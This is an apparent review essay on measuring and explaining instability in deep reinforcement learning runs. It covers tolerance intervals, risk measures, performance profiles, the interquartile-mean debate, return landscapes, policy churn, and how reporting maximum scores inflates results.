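1 − nβ^(n−1) + (n − 1)β^n

It takes 46 runs to be 95% confident that the range from the lowest to the highest score will contain at least 90% of future runs (β = 0.9). With ten runs, that confidence is only 26%. For the ten Mountain Car scores, we can be 95% confident only that their full range will contain at least about 60% of future runs.

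Patterson and colleagues used 50 runs, which is enough. Paul and Nema (2023), in *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step*, applied the same method to 30 DQN runs and aimed to cover 90% of runs with 95% confidence. By the formula above, even the full range of 30 runs gives only 82% confidence, so their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

A tolerance interval is as easy to draw as any other band, but readers may mistake it for a confidence interval. It is also calculated separately at each evaluation, so it would be identical whether one run stayed stuck at a low score or different runs took turns dipping to that score.

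### Plotting whole runs

The most direct way to show stability is to plot individual runs. Patterson and colleagues suggest ranking the runs by their average return over training and plotting the median one, which requires no additional runs. They did this for the 50 Mountain Car runs described earlier.

Paul and Nema plotted their DQN results in three ways: the mean with a confidence interval, the mean with a tolerance interval, and the median run with a tolerance interval. They varied how many times per step the agent learned from stored experience. All three plots showed better results with more frequent updates, which made learning faster and the runs more alike. The median run also showed occasional drops late in training. They used 29 of their 30 runs for this plot, because the median of an even number of runs is an average of two and might resemble neither. They did not smooth their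 curves, because a running average "hides potentially important variations".

A median run is only one example, though, and almost half of the runs could fail without changing which one is the median. Tanaka and Mahmood's method, run-wise percentile highlighting, adds a near-worst and a near-best run. It ranks the runs by average return, draws the 5th, 50th and 95th percentile runs in bold and shows all the others faintly. On the pendulum task, the 5th percentile line is a failed run. The plot would also distinguish the two imaginary experiments, since one would show a flat line at 1,000 and the other would show every line dipping. But the runs must be plotted without smoothing, which could hide the rotating dips.

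Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that the percentiles are unreliable with few runs. The worst of ten runs has only a 40% chance of being below the algorithm's true 5th percentile. With five or ten runs, it makes more sense to plot every run without assigning percentiles.

The larger drawback is clutter. One algorithm with 100 faint lines is readable, but four algorithms on the same axes already need 12 bold lines. Tanaka and Mahmood removed the faint lines from their own four-algorithm comparison.

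Another option is the functional boxplot, which ranks whole curves by how close they are to the centre of the group. For every pair of curves, it measures how much of the time each other curve lies between them, which means checking 4,950 pairs for 100 runs. It draws the most central run and shades the area covered by the most central half of the runs. The central line is a real run, but the edges of the shaded area can switch from one run to another. Percentile highlighting is simpler and probably better for finding failed runs, because a reader can follow each highlighted run from start to finish.

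### Measuring drops directly

Plots become impractical when there are dozens of tasks, but numerical measures can still summarize the variation. The short-term and long-term risk measures described earlier belong to a larger set that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2019. They separate changes within a run from differences between runs, and for each they measure dispersion (the usual amount of variation) and risk (how bad the worst cases are).

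They measure dispersion by the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For risk they use the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance:

CVaR_α(X) = E[ X | X ≤ VaR_α(X) ]

VaR_α(X) is the cutoff between the worst fraction α of outcomes and the rest, and CVaR is the average of that worst fraction. If R_t is the score at evaluation t, the change since the previous evaluation is R_t − R_(t−1), and the drawdown is R_t minus the highest score so far.

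The table applies five of the measures to the imaginary experiments, with 200 evaluations per run. Measures within a run are calculated for each run and then averaged over the ten runs. The risk measures use the worst 5% of changes or drawdowns, and the worst of the ten final scores.

| Measure | Calculation | Stuck run | Rotating dips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion across time | IQR of changes within a moving window | 0 | 0 |
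| Short-term risk across time | CVaR of changes | 0 | −4,000 |
| Long-term risk across time | CVaR of drawdowns | 0 | −4,000 |
| Dispersion across runs | IQR between runs, after smoothing each run | 0 | 0 |
| Risk across runs | CVaR of final scores | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Only the two measures of risk across time distinguish the experiments. The IQR is zero in every case because it leaves out the top and bottom quarters of values, and the failures and dips here make up less than a quarter. The final scores don't show whether a low run is stuck or only in a dip when training ends. Chan and colleagues also apply the IQR and CVaR to repeated test episodes of a finished policy, which measures how consistently it performs without further training.

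Risk across time can be measured from one run, although more runs give a better estimate for the algorithm as a whole. Comparing runs takes many more, and Chan and colleagues trained 30 runs per task in their MuJoCo experiments. SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, so comparing medians would have missed that SAC ranked better on every measure of reliability during training. Tanaka and Mahmood's 2026 experiment left out TD3, so it doesn't update this result.

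The 2019 comparison probably understates short drops, because Chan and colleagues averaged returns over recent training episodes instead of using separate test episodes. This averaging smooths the scores before any drops are measured.

The interval between evaluations can also affect these measures. Chan and colleagues divide each change by the number of steps it covers so that experiments with different intervals are comparable. This works for gradual declines, but a sudden drop looks steeper when the evaluations are closer together. Papers that use these measures therefore need to report the interval, along with the window, the amount of smoothing and α. The measures also produce several numbers for every algorithm and task, which are harder to read than a graph.

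### Performance profiles

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend a graph called a performance profile. It shows what share of runs scored above each possible threshold. For M tasks with N runs each, the height of the profile at threshold τ is

F(τ) = (1/MN) × (number of scores above τ)

For the ten Mountain Car runs, the profile is 50% at a threshold of −130 and 70% at −150. It stays at 80% from −155 down to just above −200, so no run scored in that range and a fifth of the runs failed. The profile shows the successful and failed runs as separate groups, which a standard deviation does not.

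Agarwal and colleagues pool runs from many tasks after rescaling the scores to make them comparable. Pooling makes good use of a few runs per task, but it can hide where failures occur. An algorithm that fails every time on one task in five could have the same profile as one that fails a fifth of the time on every task.

Separate profiles for each task would solve this, but Tanaka and Mahmood object that the profiles quickly become unmanageable. Their experiments with PPO and SAC on 59 tasks would need 118. A profile also has no time axis and uses only one score per run, so a dip during training affects the profile only if it changes that score.

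### The dispute over the interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarising results over many tasks with the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages the middle half of all the runs. They consider the ordinary mean unsuitable because one or two tasks with enormous scores can dominate it. The median across tasks can stay the same even if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half of them. Extreme scores can't dominate the IQM, but poor results on many tasks still lower it.

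Their main evidence comes from 26 Atari games on which agents train for only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. They trained five algorithms 100 times per game. To see how many runs a comparison needs, they compared one algorithm's scores with artificially raised ones. The median required 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement reliably and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. The IQM required far fewer. Their bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the runs separately within each game, were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

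This is a strong argument for the IQM when each run takes a lot of compute. Patterson and colleagues object that the IQM can also hide failures that users need to know about. They saw rare but disastrous DQN runs in almost every environment they tried. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away instead of landing. In Cliff World, some got stuck in a corner in every episode and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. They argue that researchers who discard DQN's disastrous runs are "simply ignoring its shortcomings".

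The IQM of the ten Mountain Car scores is −134.6, about ten points better than the mean, and it excludes both failed runs. It would be the same however badly those runs had failed. Paul and Nema allow 2,000 steps per episode on Mountain Car instead of 200. If the two failed cars still never got out of the valley under that limit, they would each score −2,000 and the mean would fall to −505, but the IQM would still be −134.6.

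The two sides disagree less than these examples suggest. Patterson and colleagues accept the IQM for large collections of tasks, where some games are trivial and others nearly impossible, and they report that its proponents intended it for this use. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend publishing performance profiles and the scores of all runs, which would show many of the failures that the IQM leaves out.

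But pooling many tasks doesn't remove the problem entirely. With 26 games and ten runs each, the IQM discards the lowest 65 of 260 scores. An algorithm that fails disastrously in 5% of its runs would have about 13 such scores, and the IQM could discard all of them. The IQM is a reasonable way to compare typical performance across many tasks, but it is a poor measure of reliability. For a single task, "IQM −134.6, with two failures in ten runs" would be much more useful to a reader than the IQM and its interval alone.

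## Why does a single run jump from one evaluation to the next?

Large jumps in a locomotion run probably come mostly from real changes in the policy. An update changes the network's weights very slightly, the robot moves almost exactly as before, and then a single misstep ends the episode or leaves the robot stuck. The best evidence comes from *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), which found many policies prone to such failures. For some of them, roughly one in ten single updates cut the return by more than half.

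### Telling noise from a real change

To check whether a drop is real, an experimenter can save the policies from before and during it and test both on many more episodes. In the earlier example, a policy scores either 5,000 or 500 with equal chances. Two ten-episode evaluations of that policy could easily give 4,100 and 1,850, which looks like a collapse. With 500 episodes, the standard deviation of the average falls from about 710 to 100, and both tests would give about 2,750. If the second policy were actually worse, a gap would remain.

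The comparison should use only the new episodes. The experimenter picked this evaluation because its score was low, and an unusually low score is often partly due to bad luck, which would carry over into an average that included the old episodes. Starting both policies from the same set of positions also helps, because then neither gets an easier test.

Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for entire training runs. They trained PPO with 30 seeds on each of seven tasks and tested every policy from the same 500 starting states. They measured how far a policy had slipped with a quantity they call degradation:

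δ = (best − current) / (best − min(current, mean))

Here "best" and "mean" are the highest and average returns of all policies so far in the run. With a best return of 5,000, a mean of 3,000 and a current return of 4,000, δ is 0.5, because the run has lost half of its best policy's lead over the mean.

Median degradation was 0.02 on a simple lunar landing task, but 0.23 on Hopper and 0.44 on Walker2d. With 500 episodes per policy, evaluation noise can't account for much of this degradation. However, Echevarrieta and colleagues switched off the rescaling of state measurements on every task, even where the standard settings use it, which may have made some runs less stable than usual.

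They also compared ways of tracking a run that take less compute. Tests with only five episodes followed the 500-episode curve closely, including its drops. An average over the last 50 training episodes was smoother than the policy's true performance. It often rose almost steadily, and drops appeared late or looked smaller than they were. A training-return curve can therefore hide real drops even for a single run.

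Bjorck and colleagues found that on some tasks, evaluation noise is small compared with the variation between runs. It could still be large compared with the changes within a single run, so retesting remains worthwhile.

### What one more update can do

Rahn and colleagues removed evaluation noise by using a deterministic simulator, switching off random actions and always starting the robot from the same position. Each set of network weights, θ, then has exactly one return, R(θ). They call this mapping from weights to returns the return landscape, where the weights are a location and the return is the height of the ground there.

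An agent never stays in one place on this map, because training keeps changing the weights. The size and direction of the next update depend partly on chance, such as which past experiences the algorithm draws from its store. Rahn and colleagues therefore looked at the post-update return distribution, the range of returns that a policy could have after one more random update:

R(u(θ, X))

The function u is the algorithm's update rule and X is the random part of the update.

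They took ten checkpoints from each of 20 runs per algorithm (TD3, SAC and PPO), or 600 policies in total. They then applied 1,000 separate updates to each policy, each time starting from the original weights, and tested each result for one episode of up to 1,000 steps, which makes 600,000 test episodes for one task. The main experiments covered Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d in Brax, a fast physics simulator.

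To count failures, they defined the left-tail probability:

LTP = P(0 ≤ Y < ½ × mode of Y)

Y is the return after an update, and its mode is the most common value. The mode is a better reference than the mean, because failures pull the mean down. If 90% of updates give a return of 4,000 and the rest give zero, the mode is 4,000 and the left-tail probability is 10%.

Many policies had a left-tail probability above zero, and the highest values were around 10%. Other policies with the same average return almost never failed. Rahn and colleagues show two SAC policies for Hopper whose returns are so similar that an ordinary evaluation score would not distinguish them. One has a curved gait that is sometimes faster but often fails after an update, while the other hops upright, can be slower, and is very stable.

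These percentages are large enough to explain TD3's drops if a failing policy fails from most starting positions. The 30% drop rate from 2023 would then follow if about 3.5% of evaluations tested a failing policy. But Rahn and colleagues tested each updated policy from only one starting position, whereas a normal evaluation averages about ten episodes. Even if a failed episode earns nothing, it takes five failures in ten to halve the average. If each episode failed independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of at least five failures would be only 0.2%.

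So when a ten-episode score halves, the policy has usually failed from many starting positions. There is some evidence that this happens for PPO, where the drops that Echevarrieta and colleagues measured appear in averages over 500 starting states. The evidence for TD3 is weaker. Fujimoto and Gu found in 2021 that a finished policy usually got similar scores in its ten test episodes. The most useful check would be to apply single updates to TD3 policies and test each updated policy from many starting positions.

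### How a small change leads to a fall

To see what goes wrong, Rahn and colleagues picked ten failure-prone TD3 policies for each task. For each one they compared two updated versions, one with a normal return and one with less than half the usual return. The sequence was nearly always the same:

1. The update slightly changes the motor commands that the policy gives in each state.
2. Both versions move with almost the same gait and collect reward at almost the same rate, often for hundreds of steps.
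3. Small differences in position and speed build up until one robot makes a misstep.
4. That robot falls or gets stuck, and it earns little or nothing from then on.

The failing policy performs as well as the other policy until the misstep, and then loses most of the remaining reward.

How much a misstep lowers the score depends on the task and on when it happens. Suppose a Walker2d robot earns 3 points per step, or 3,000 in a full episode. A fall ends the episode, so the robot scores 900 if it falls at step 300 but 2,700 if it makes the same kind of mistake at step 900, which is barely visible in the curve.

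HalfCheetah episodes don't end after a fall, so the robot can recover. In a 1,000-step episode, a robot that earns 8 points per step and gets stuck at step 300 scores 2,400 if it never gets up, but 6,400 if it starts running again 200 steps later. Rahn and colleagues saw both outcomes.

More recently, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) repeated the single-update measurement for PPO in *Moments Matter*. They trained ten agents on each of the four Brax tasks and calculated the standard deviation of the returns after one update. The table shows their results next to the degradation figures for whole PPO runs.

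| Task | Effect of a fall | Median degradation over training (Echevarrieta and colleagues) | Standard deviation after one update (Jabs and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Ends the episode | 0.44 | 799 |
| HalfCheetah | Episode continues | 0.32 | 265 |
| Ant | Usually ends the episode | 0.30 | 106 |
| Hopper | Ends the episode | 0.23 | 234 |

Walker2d is the least stable by both measures, as we would expect if falls greatly reduce the return there. For comparison, a policy that scored 3,000 after 92% of updates and zero after the other 8% would have a standard deviation of about 810. But HalfCheetah is higher than Hopper in both columns, so early endings can't be the whole explanation. Part of the difference arises because HalfCheetah returns are much larger.

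### Why small differences grow

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, give a mathematical account of how this sensitivity can arise without any randomness. In a chaotic system, two trajectories that start close together separate exponentially:

distance after t steps ≈ e^(λt) × initial distance

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is 0.02, an initial difference of one millionth grows to 1 in about 690 steps, well within a 1,000-step episode. The difference then stops growing because the robots' joints have a limited range of motion, but by then the two robots may be doing completely different things.

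Discounting works in the other direction. Wang and colleagues show that the return can stop being a smooth function of the policy's weights if trajectories separate faster than the discount shrinks later rewards, which means λ > −ln γ. For a discount factor γ of 0.99, the threshold is about 0.01. Above it, they can guarantee only that a small change Δ in the weights alters the return by at most a constant times

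Δ^(−ln γ / λ)

With λ = 0.02 the exponent is about one half, so in the worst case, making an update 10,000 times smaller would reduce the change in return by a factor of only 100.

This result applies to episodes that never end. Wang and colleagues point out that the return is smooth if episodes have a fixed length and the physics is smooth, so the theory doesn't strictly apply to a 1,000-step test. But a smooth function can still be extremely steep, which would have much the same practical effect on a training curve.

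### Why many drops are brief

If a tiny change can ruin a policy, another tiny change may repair it. Rahn and colleagues found indirect support for this by mixing the weights of two trained policies:

θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the second policy to the first. There is no obvious reason to expect a blend of two neural networks to be able to walk.

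For each task, they sampled 500 pairs of policies from the same run and 500 from different runs, and tested 100 mixtures of each pair's weights. They added a little random noise to the weights of each mixture to estimate the average return around it, and counted a collapse whenever this average fell below 10% of the weaker original policy's return. There were almost no collapses between policies from the same run, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. When the policies came from different runs, the line between their weights often crossed wide regions where the robot could barely move. PPO agents on four Atari games showed the same contrast.

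This suggests that each run settles into one broad region of good policies with small pockets of failure inside it. A run that lands in a pocket doesn't have to learn to walk again, because a few more updates will probably move it back out.

It also suggests that brief drops should come in clusters. Suppose a TD3 run spends 100,000 steps in a part of the landscape where 10% of policies fail. With an evaluation every 5,000 steps, about two of its 20 scores would be low. If neighbouring scores were independent, the evaluation after a low score would have a 90% chance of being normal. The run would then have short drops close together and might have none after moving to a safer area.

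However, the interpolation experiment doesn't measure how long drops last, and a training run doesn't follow the straight line between its checkpoints. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained agents on three versions of a simple balancing task. The versions had the same physics and rewards, but each mixed the state measurements together in a different way. They introduced the versions one after another, and the agents kept training on the earlier ones.

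All four algorithms tested, including SAC and DDPG, suffered a sharp drop on an earlier version after at least one switch, followed by a partial or full recovery. For SAC, the return stayed high along the straight line between checkpoints even though it dipped during the training run. For DDPG and DQN, the return dipped along the line too. So a straight path with high return between two policies doesn't prevent a drop during training, and some algorithms don't reliably have such a path even within a run.

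Those drops followed a deliberate change of task, so they may have a different cause from the drops in an ordinary TD3 run. They are also unusually easy to see in an averaged curve, because all 50 runs switched tasks at the same step, which made the drops coincide, and because Pusch and colleagues tested the agents every 15 steps after each switch.

### Does the critic cause the drops?

An inaccurate critic could push the policy in a bad direction, but a policy can be fragile even when no critic is involved. Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to copy the actions of TD3 policies, without using a critic in this training or in the single updates that followed. The copies had about the same average left-tail probability as policies trained by TD3. Part of the problem must therefore lie in how the policy's small errors affect what happens in the environment.

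The critic may still add to the jumps between evaluations. Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025), in *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, studied this on cart-pole, where a cart must move left or right to keep a pole upright. Their method learns a Q-function, the same kind of estimate a critic makes. It repeatedly calculates target values from a fixed dataset, fits a neural network to them, and forms a policy that always takes the action with the higher estimate.

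Wissmann and colleagues removed the suspected causes of these jumps one at a time. Normally the training targets depend on the network's own earlier estimates, so errors can feed back into training. The researchers first replaced these estimates with returns from simulated episodes in a learned model of the cart, and then replaced the learned model with the true equations of motion. Each change made good policies more common and collapses rarer. But even with the true equations, only 28% of iterations produced a policy that kept the pole up for 5,000 steps from all 1,000 test positions. In one case, the policy from iteration 18 passed this test and the policy from iteration 19 collapsed completely.

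They then saved the targets from each of the first 20 iterations and retrained the next network with 100 different seeds. Although the targets were identical, the resulting policies varied widely in performance at nearly every iteration. Neither training error nor validation error predicted which networks would produce good policies.

The jumps in a single run's score seem to come from the shape of the true Q-function. When Wissmann and colleagues plotted it for 10,000 slightly different pole angles, it rose and fell sharply between neighbouring angles, even though the simulation had no randomness. A neural network fits a smoother curve, so it overestimates some values and underestimates others. Where the two actions have similar values, a small error can make the wrong one look better, and a few wrong actions in a row are enough to drop the pole.

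This is strong evidence that accurate targets don't guarantee a stable policy, but we can't infer much from it about how often to expect TD3 to collapse. The networks had only 64 hidden units, the data came from a random policy, and every iteration trained a new network. TD3 changes its critics gradually and keeps collecting data, which gives it a chance to correct mistakes.

Jabs and colleagues looked for a link between critic errors and instability in PPO. After single updates, the correlation between the critic's estimates and actual returns was 0.74 on HalfCheetah but 0.20 on Walker2d, where returns varied most. They argue that poor agreement between estimates and returns makes updates unstable. However, Ant had the smallest spread of returns despite a correlation of 0.49, so the pattern across four tasks is not very convincing.

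### Policy churn

A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an update based on a few states also changes the policy in others. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured this effect for two algorithms related to DQN on 15 Atari games by counting the states in which the action with the highest estimated value changed.

A single update changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of states. The median guess among more than 50 researchers was that a change of that size would take 1,000 updates. At the measured rate, the preferred action in each state would change about a million times over the ten million updates of a typical DQN run.

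Schaul and colleagues then tested possible causes. Churn stayed high when they kept the training data fixed and when they trained on actual returns instead of the network's own estimates. It fell sharply when they trained only a linear function instead of the deep network. They concluded that churn most likely comes from noisy updates combined with a network in which every update can affect every state.

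But most churn is harmless. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the score had stopped changing. Often several actions lead to the same result, for example when the ball is far away and the paddle has plenty of time to move. Churn constantly changes the policy in small ways, but the score drops only if those changes affect states where the choice of action matters. A robot mid-stride probably has less room for error than a paddle in Pong.

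In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) also found churn in PPO, TD3 and SAC on robot tasks. In TD3 and SAC, churn can cause more churn. An update to the critic also changes its estimates for other states, which changes the direction of the actor's updates. The critic's next targets then depend on the actor's new actions.

In PPO, churn weakens the clipping that is supposed to keep updates small. PPO applies clipping only to states in the current batch, so the policy can change much more in other states, including ones from a batch it has just learned from. Tang and Berseth measured churn and average returns but not the number of sudden drops, so it is unclear how many drops churn causes.

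### Drops that don't recover

A broad region of good policies can't explain why some runs collapse and never recover. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) connects such collapses in PPO, on both Atari and MuJoCo tasks, to a decline in the network's representation, the internal features it calculates from each state. As the features got worse, clipping became less effective and failed to prevent the collapse, probably because when very different states produce nearly the same features, an update meant for one changes the policy in all of them.

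A single disturbance can also damage a run permanently. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026), one brief spike in the learning rate made PPO collapse irreversibly on HalfCheetah, while TD3 and SAC, which had reached similar returns beforehand, kept learning normally. The spike was artificial, so this result doesn't show that TD3 avoids brief drops in ordinary training.

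Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new after long training. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including less varied internal features and dormant neurons. It also finds that, in PPO agents that draw their actions from a normal distribution, plasticity loss is linked to the width of that distribution, which can shrink too early in training. An agent that already performs well on an unchanging task could lose plasticity without any drop in its score.

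A single-run curve can distinguish some of these cases. After a brief drop, the score returns to its old level within a few evaluations and the neighbouring checkpoints give normal returns when retested, whereas every checkpoint after a lasting collapse scores badly. Detecting loss of plasticity requires a separate experiment, such as training the old network and a freshly initialised one on the same new task and comparing how fast they learn.

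## When does the hidden variation change a conclusion?

The averaged curve is the right way to compare algorithms by their average score, and the variation it hides rarely changes which one scores higher. That variation matters more when a paper compares algorithms by their best scores, and it matters most when someone has to use a single policy without testing it first.

### The case for averaging

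The mean over independent runs is an unbiased estimate of an algorithm's expected score, and one run is a poor substitute. Patterson and colleagues compare this to animal research, where researchers don't judge a species of rat by one animal's trip through a maze. In their example, a single agent learned a near-optimal route through a simple maze, but they note that it may have been lucky. When they trained 30 such agents, the best and worst differed widely.

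By choosing which run to show, a researcher can make the same algorithm look much better or much worse than it typically does, without altering any data. In the earlier worked example, where the lasting differences between runs had a standard deviation of 900, the best of ten runs would be about 1,390 points above the average and the worst about as far below it.

Unsmoothed plots of several algorithms are also hard to read. Suppose one algorithm scores 500 points higher than another on average, and both vary as in that example. At any evaluation, a single run of the worse algorithm has a 39% chance of beating a single run of the better one, so the two lines would cross often. Averaging ten runs of each algorithm over a window of ten evaluations lowers the chance to 12%.

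Some users need only the mean. Someone who trains 1,000 agents and cares only about their total reward will get about 1,000 times the mean, however unevenly the agents perform.

Patterson and colleagues recommend reporting the mean with a confidence interval when mean performance matters most. They think the mean alone can be sensible when a highly random environment causes most of the variation. In a dice game, for example, a low score often comes from bad rolls rather than a bad policy. But if every agent has to behave reasonably, they recommend showing the spread as well. Simulated locomotion seems closer to the second case, because large drops there probably come mostly from changes in the policy.

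### Two headline numbers for one algorithm

A paper's headline number depends on how it summarises the training curve. In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues trained agents for one million steps, with ten runs per task, and summarised the results in two ways. They reported the "max average return", the highest average score at any point in training, for their main comparison, and the average over the last ten evaluations for a second comparison that tested the parts of TD3 separately.

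Each cell below gives the maximum, then the average over the last ten evaluations, then how much lower the average is. The re-tuned DDPG uses TD3's network design and settings but none of its three main changes to the algorithm.

| Task | TD3 | DDPG | Re-tuned DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,637 / 9,533 (1%) | 3,306 / 3,163 (4%) | 8,577 / 8,401 (2%) |
| Hopper | 3,564 / 3,305 (7%) | 2,020 / 1,732 (14%) | 1,860 / 1,062 (43%) |
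| Walker2d | 4,683 / 4,565 (3%) | 1,844 / 1,521 (18%) | 3,098 / 2,362 (24%) |
| Ant | 4,372 / 4,185 (4%) | 1,005 / 816 (19%) | 889 / 564 (37%) |

TD3 comes first on every task by both measures, so the paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on which one is used, but the size of TD3's lead does. On Hopper, TD3 scores 1.9 times as much as the re-tuned DDPG by the maximum and 3.1 times as much by the last ten evaluations. The maximum understates TD3's advantage here because it counts a level that DDPG reached but didn't keep.

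The gap between the two versions of DDPG also depends on the measure. On Hopper, the original settings beat the re-tuned ones by 9% at the maximum but by 63% over the last ten evaluations. These summaries can't show whether the re-tuned runs had declined permanently or were in temporary dips when training ended.

### Why a maximum is too high

The highest of many noisy scores is usually one that had some luck. Patterson and colleagues state this as an inequality about choosing hyperparameters, and it applies equally to choosing a checkpoint:

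E[max Ḡᵢ] ≥ max E[Gᵢ]

When policies are compared by their measured average returns, the highest measured value is, on average, at least as high as the true expected return of the best policy.

For 200 independent scores from the same normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. It is 1.54 for ten scores and 3.24 for 1,000. An experimenter who evaluates more often will therefore tend to report a higher maximum, even if training is the same.

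How much of this excess is luck depends on the number of test episodes. In the worked example, the standard deviation is 800 points for instability and 190 for the noise in a ten-episode score, which combine to 822. If a run stays at the same general level for 200 evaluations, its maximum will be about 2,260 points above that level. About 95% of this excess comes from the chosen policy being better than the run's usual level, so it would score only about 120 points less on fresh episodes. With one episode per evaluation, the maximum would be about 2,750 points above the usual level, and the chosen policy would score about 990 points less when retested.

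A carefully measured maximum is a fair estimate of the best policy a run visited, but not of the algorithm's usual performance. Assuming normally distributed scores probably exaggerates the gap between the two for locomotion, where the robot's top speed limits scores and the large deviations are falls. If a run scores 5,000 except during dips, its maximum is the same as its usual score.

Choosing agents by their highest score also favours those whose scores vary more. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms with ten seeds on each of five Atari games, then played 100 games with each trained agent. Some agents' scores varied widely from game to game. Suppose one agent averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 50, and another averages 900 with a standard deviation of 200. After ten games each, their highest scores will be about 1,080 and 1,210, so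 the agent with the lower average will usually win. One remedy Clary and colleagues suggest is to test the winner again.

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning for language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose checkpoint scored 66.7% on a trivia test of about 36 questions but 55.6% on a 500-question version. With 36 questions, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so an 11-point drop is unsurprising for a checkpoint chosen partly because it had scored well.

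### The average of maxima and the maximum of an average

"Max average return" can mean the average of each run's maximum or the maximum of the averaged curve. Suppose one run scores 1,000 and then 5,000, while another scores 5,000 and then 1,000. The average of their maxima is 5,000, but their averaged curve is flat at 3,000. The maximum of the averaged curve can never exceed the average of the maxima, and the gap is largest when runs peak at different times.

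In the worked example, the average of the ten runs' maxima would be about 2,260 points above the usual level. The maximum of their averaged curve would be only about 710 points above it, or less than 230 if the researcher had also smoothed the curve over ten evaluations. Fujimoto and colleagues don't specify in their 2018 paper which kind of maximum they used. Their maximum for TD3 on Hopper is 259 points above the late average. If scores were level and normally distributed, that gap would imply a within-run standard deviation of about 94 for an average of maxima, but about 300 for the maximum of an averaged curve.

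Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, dealt with this problem explicitly. Their method, ARS, makes random changes to a simple linear policy and moves it towards the changes that score best. They wanted to compare it with PPO, SAC and other algorithms, but took those scores from published graphs, which showed only averages over runs. They therefore averaged their own three runs first and took the maximum afterwards:

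R_max = max over i ≤ h of (Rᵢ⁽¹⁾ + Rᵢ⁽²⁾ + Rᵢ⁽³⁾) / 3

Rᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the reward of run j at iteration i, and h is the iteration at which the first of the three runs used up its allowed steps. Mania and colleagues call averaging each run's maximum the natural choice, but it would have given ARS an unfair advantage over the published curves. The comparison was still imperfect because the SAC curves averaged five runs, which lowers chance peaks more than averaging three does.

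They also took a maximum when choosing hyperparameters, using the settings for each task that reached a target score fastest on three fixed seeds. On Walker2d, these settings took an average of 24,000 episodes to reach the target. When they repeated the training with 100 new seeds, only about 20% of the runs succeeded.

Luck in the selection could explain this. If every setting had a 20% chance of success on each seed, 0.8% of settings would succeed on all three seeds. The Walker2d grid had up to 192 settings, so one or two would probably do so by chance.

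Recent comparisons suggest that the choice of summary matters mainly when methods have similar scores. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a paper on training language models, reports results for each method's best checkpoint and for a checkpoint taken at the same point in training for every method. Using the best checkpoint raised scores by an average of 1.98 points for the older methods and 1.71 for the new ones. The main leads remained, but several pairs of methods less than a point apart switched order.

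*BiGym 2.0*, a robotics benchmark by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), shows a clearer reversal among methods for teaching a simulated humanoid to do household tasks. Two of the methods, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learn by imitating human demonstrations. On a plate-moving task, ACT had the highest average peak among the methods with three runs each, but Diffusion Policy had the highest average over the last five checkpoints.

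Each peak was the best of about 20 checkpoints, with 100 test episodes per checkpoint. If a method's true success rate stayed at 50%, the best of 20 such test results would be about 59%. Zhang and colleagues use the last five checkpoints for their main results, partly because picking the best checkpoint would mean selecting and scoring it on the same episodes.

### The policy at a random stopping point

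Someone who stops training gets one policy from one run, and without testing that policy, they can't know whether training stopped during a dip. If one of the last ten evaluations scores half the normal return, the average of the ten falls by only 5%, but a user who stops at that evaluation gets a policy with half the normal return.

This is a practical problem in offline reinforcement learning, where users often can't test a policy before deploying it and, as Fujimoto and Gu found, scores vary widely late in training. Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues (2022) designed their scoring around this risk in *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They compared nine algorithms on a simulation of industrial control problems such as running a turbine. Their 16 datasets differed in the quality of the recorded behaviour and the amount of random exploration.

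They scored each algorithm on each dataset as follows:

1. Train with five seeds and regularly test the current policy, averaging over ten episodes each time.
2. Keep the last 10% of the scores from each run.
3. Pool the scores from all five runs and report the tenth percentile.

If each run contributed 20 late scores, the tenth percentile would be roughly the tenth-lowest of the 100 scores. A user who stopped one of these runs at a random late evaluation would have about a 90% chance of getting a policy at least that good. Swazinna and colleagues argue that a mean would be much less appropriate because it doesn't reflect the risk of deploying a policy much worse than average.

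MOOSE and WSBC, two algorithms that plan with a learned model of the system, did best overall. One or the other had the highest tenth percentile on 13 of the 16 datasets. But the paper reports no means, so readers can't tell whether averages would have ranked the algorithms differently.

The earlier paper *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2020) allows a partial check, because it reports both mean curves and tenth percentiles for MOOSE and three competitors. MOOSE's rank was the same by both measures on all three locomotion tasks. It came first on Hopper and Walker2d and third on Swimmer, behind the same two algorithms by either measure. The tenth percentile did show how far behind some competitors were in bad cases. On Walker2d, it was 114 for MOOSE, 92 for the runner-up and −7 for the weakest competitor.

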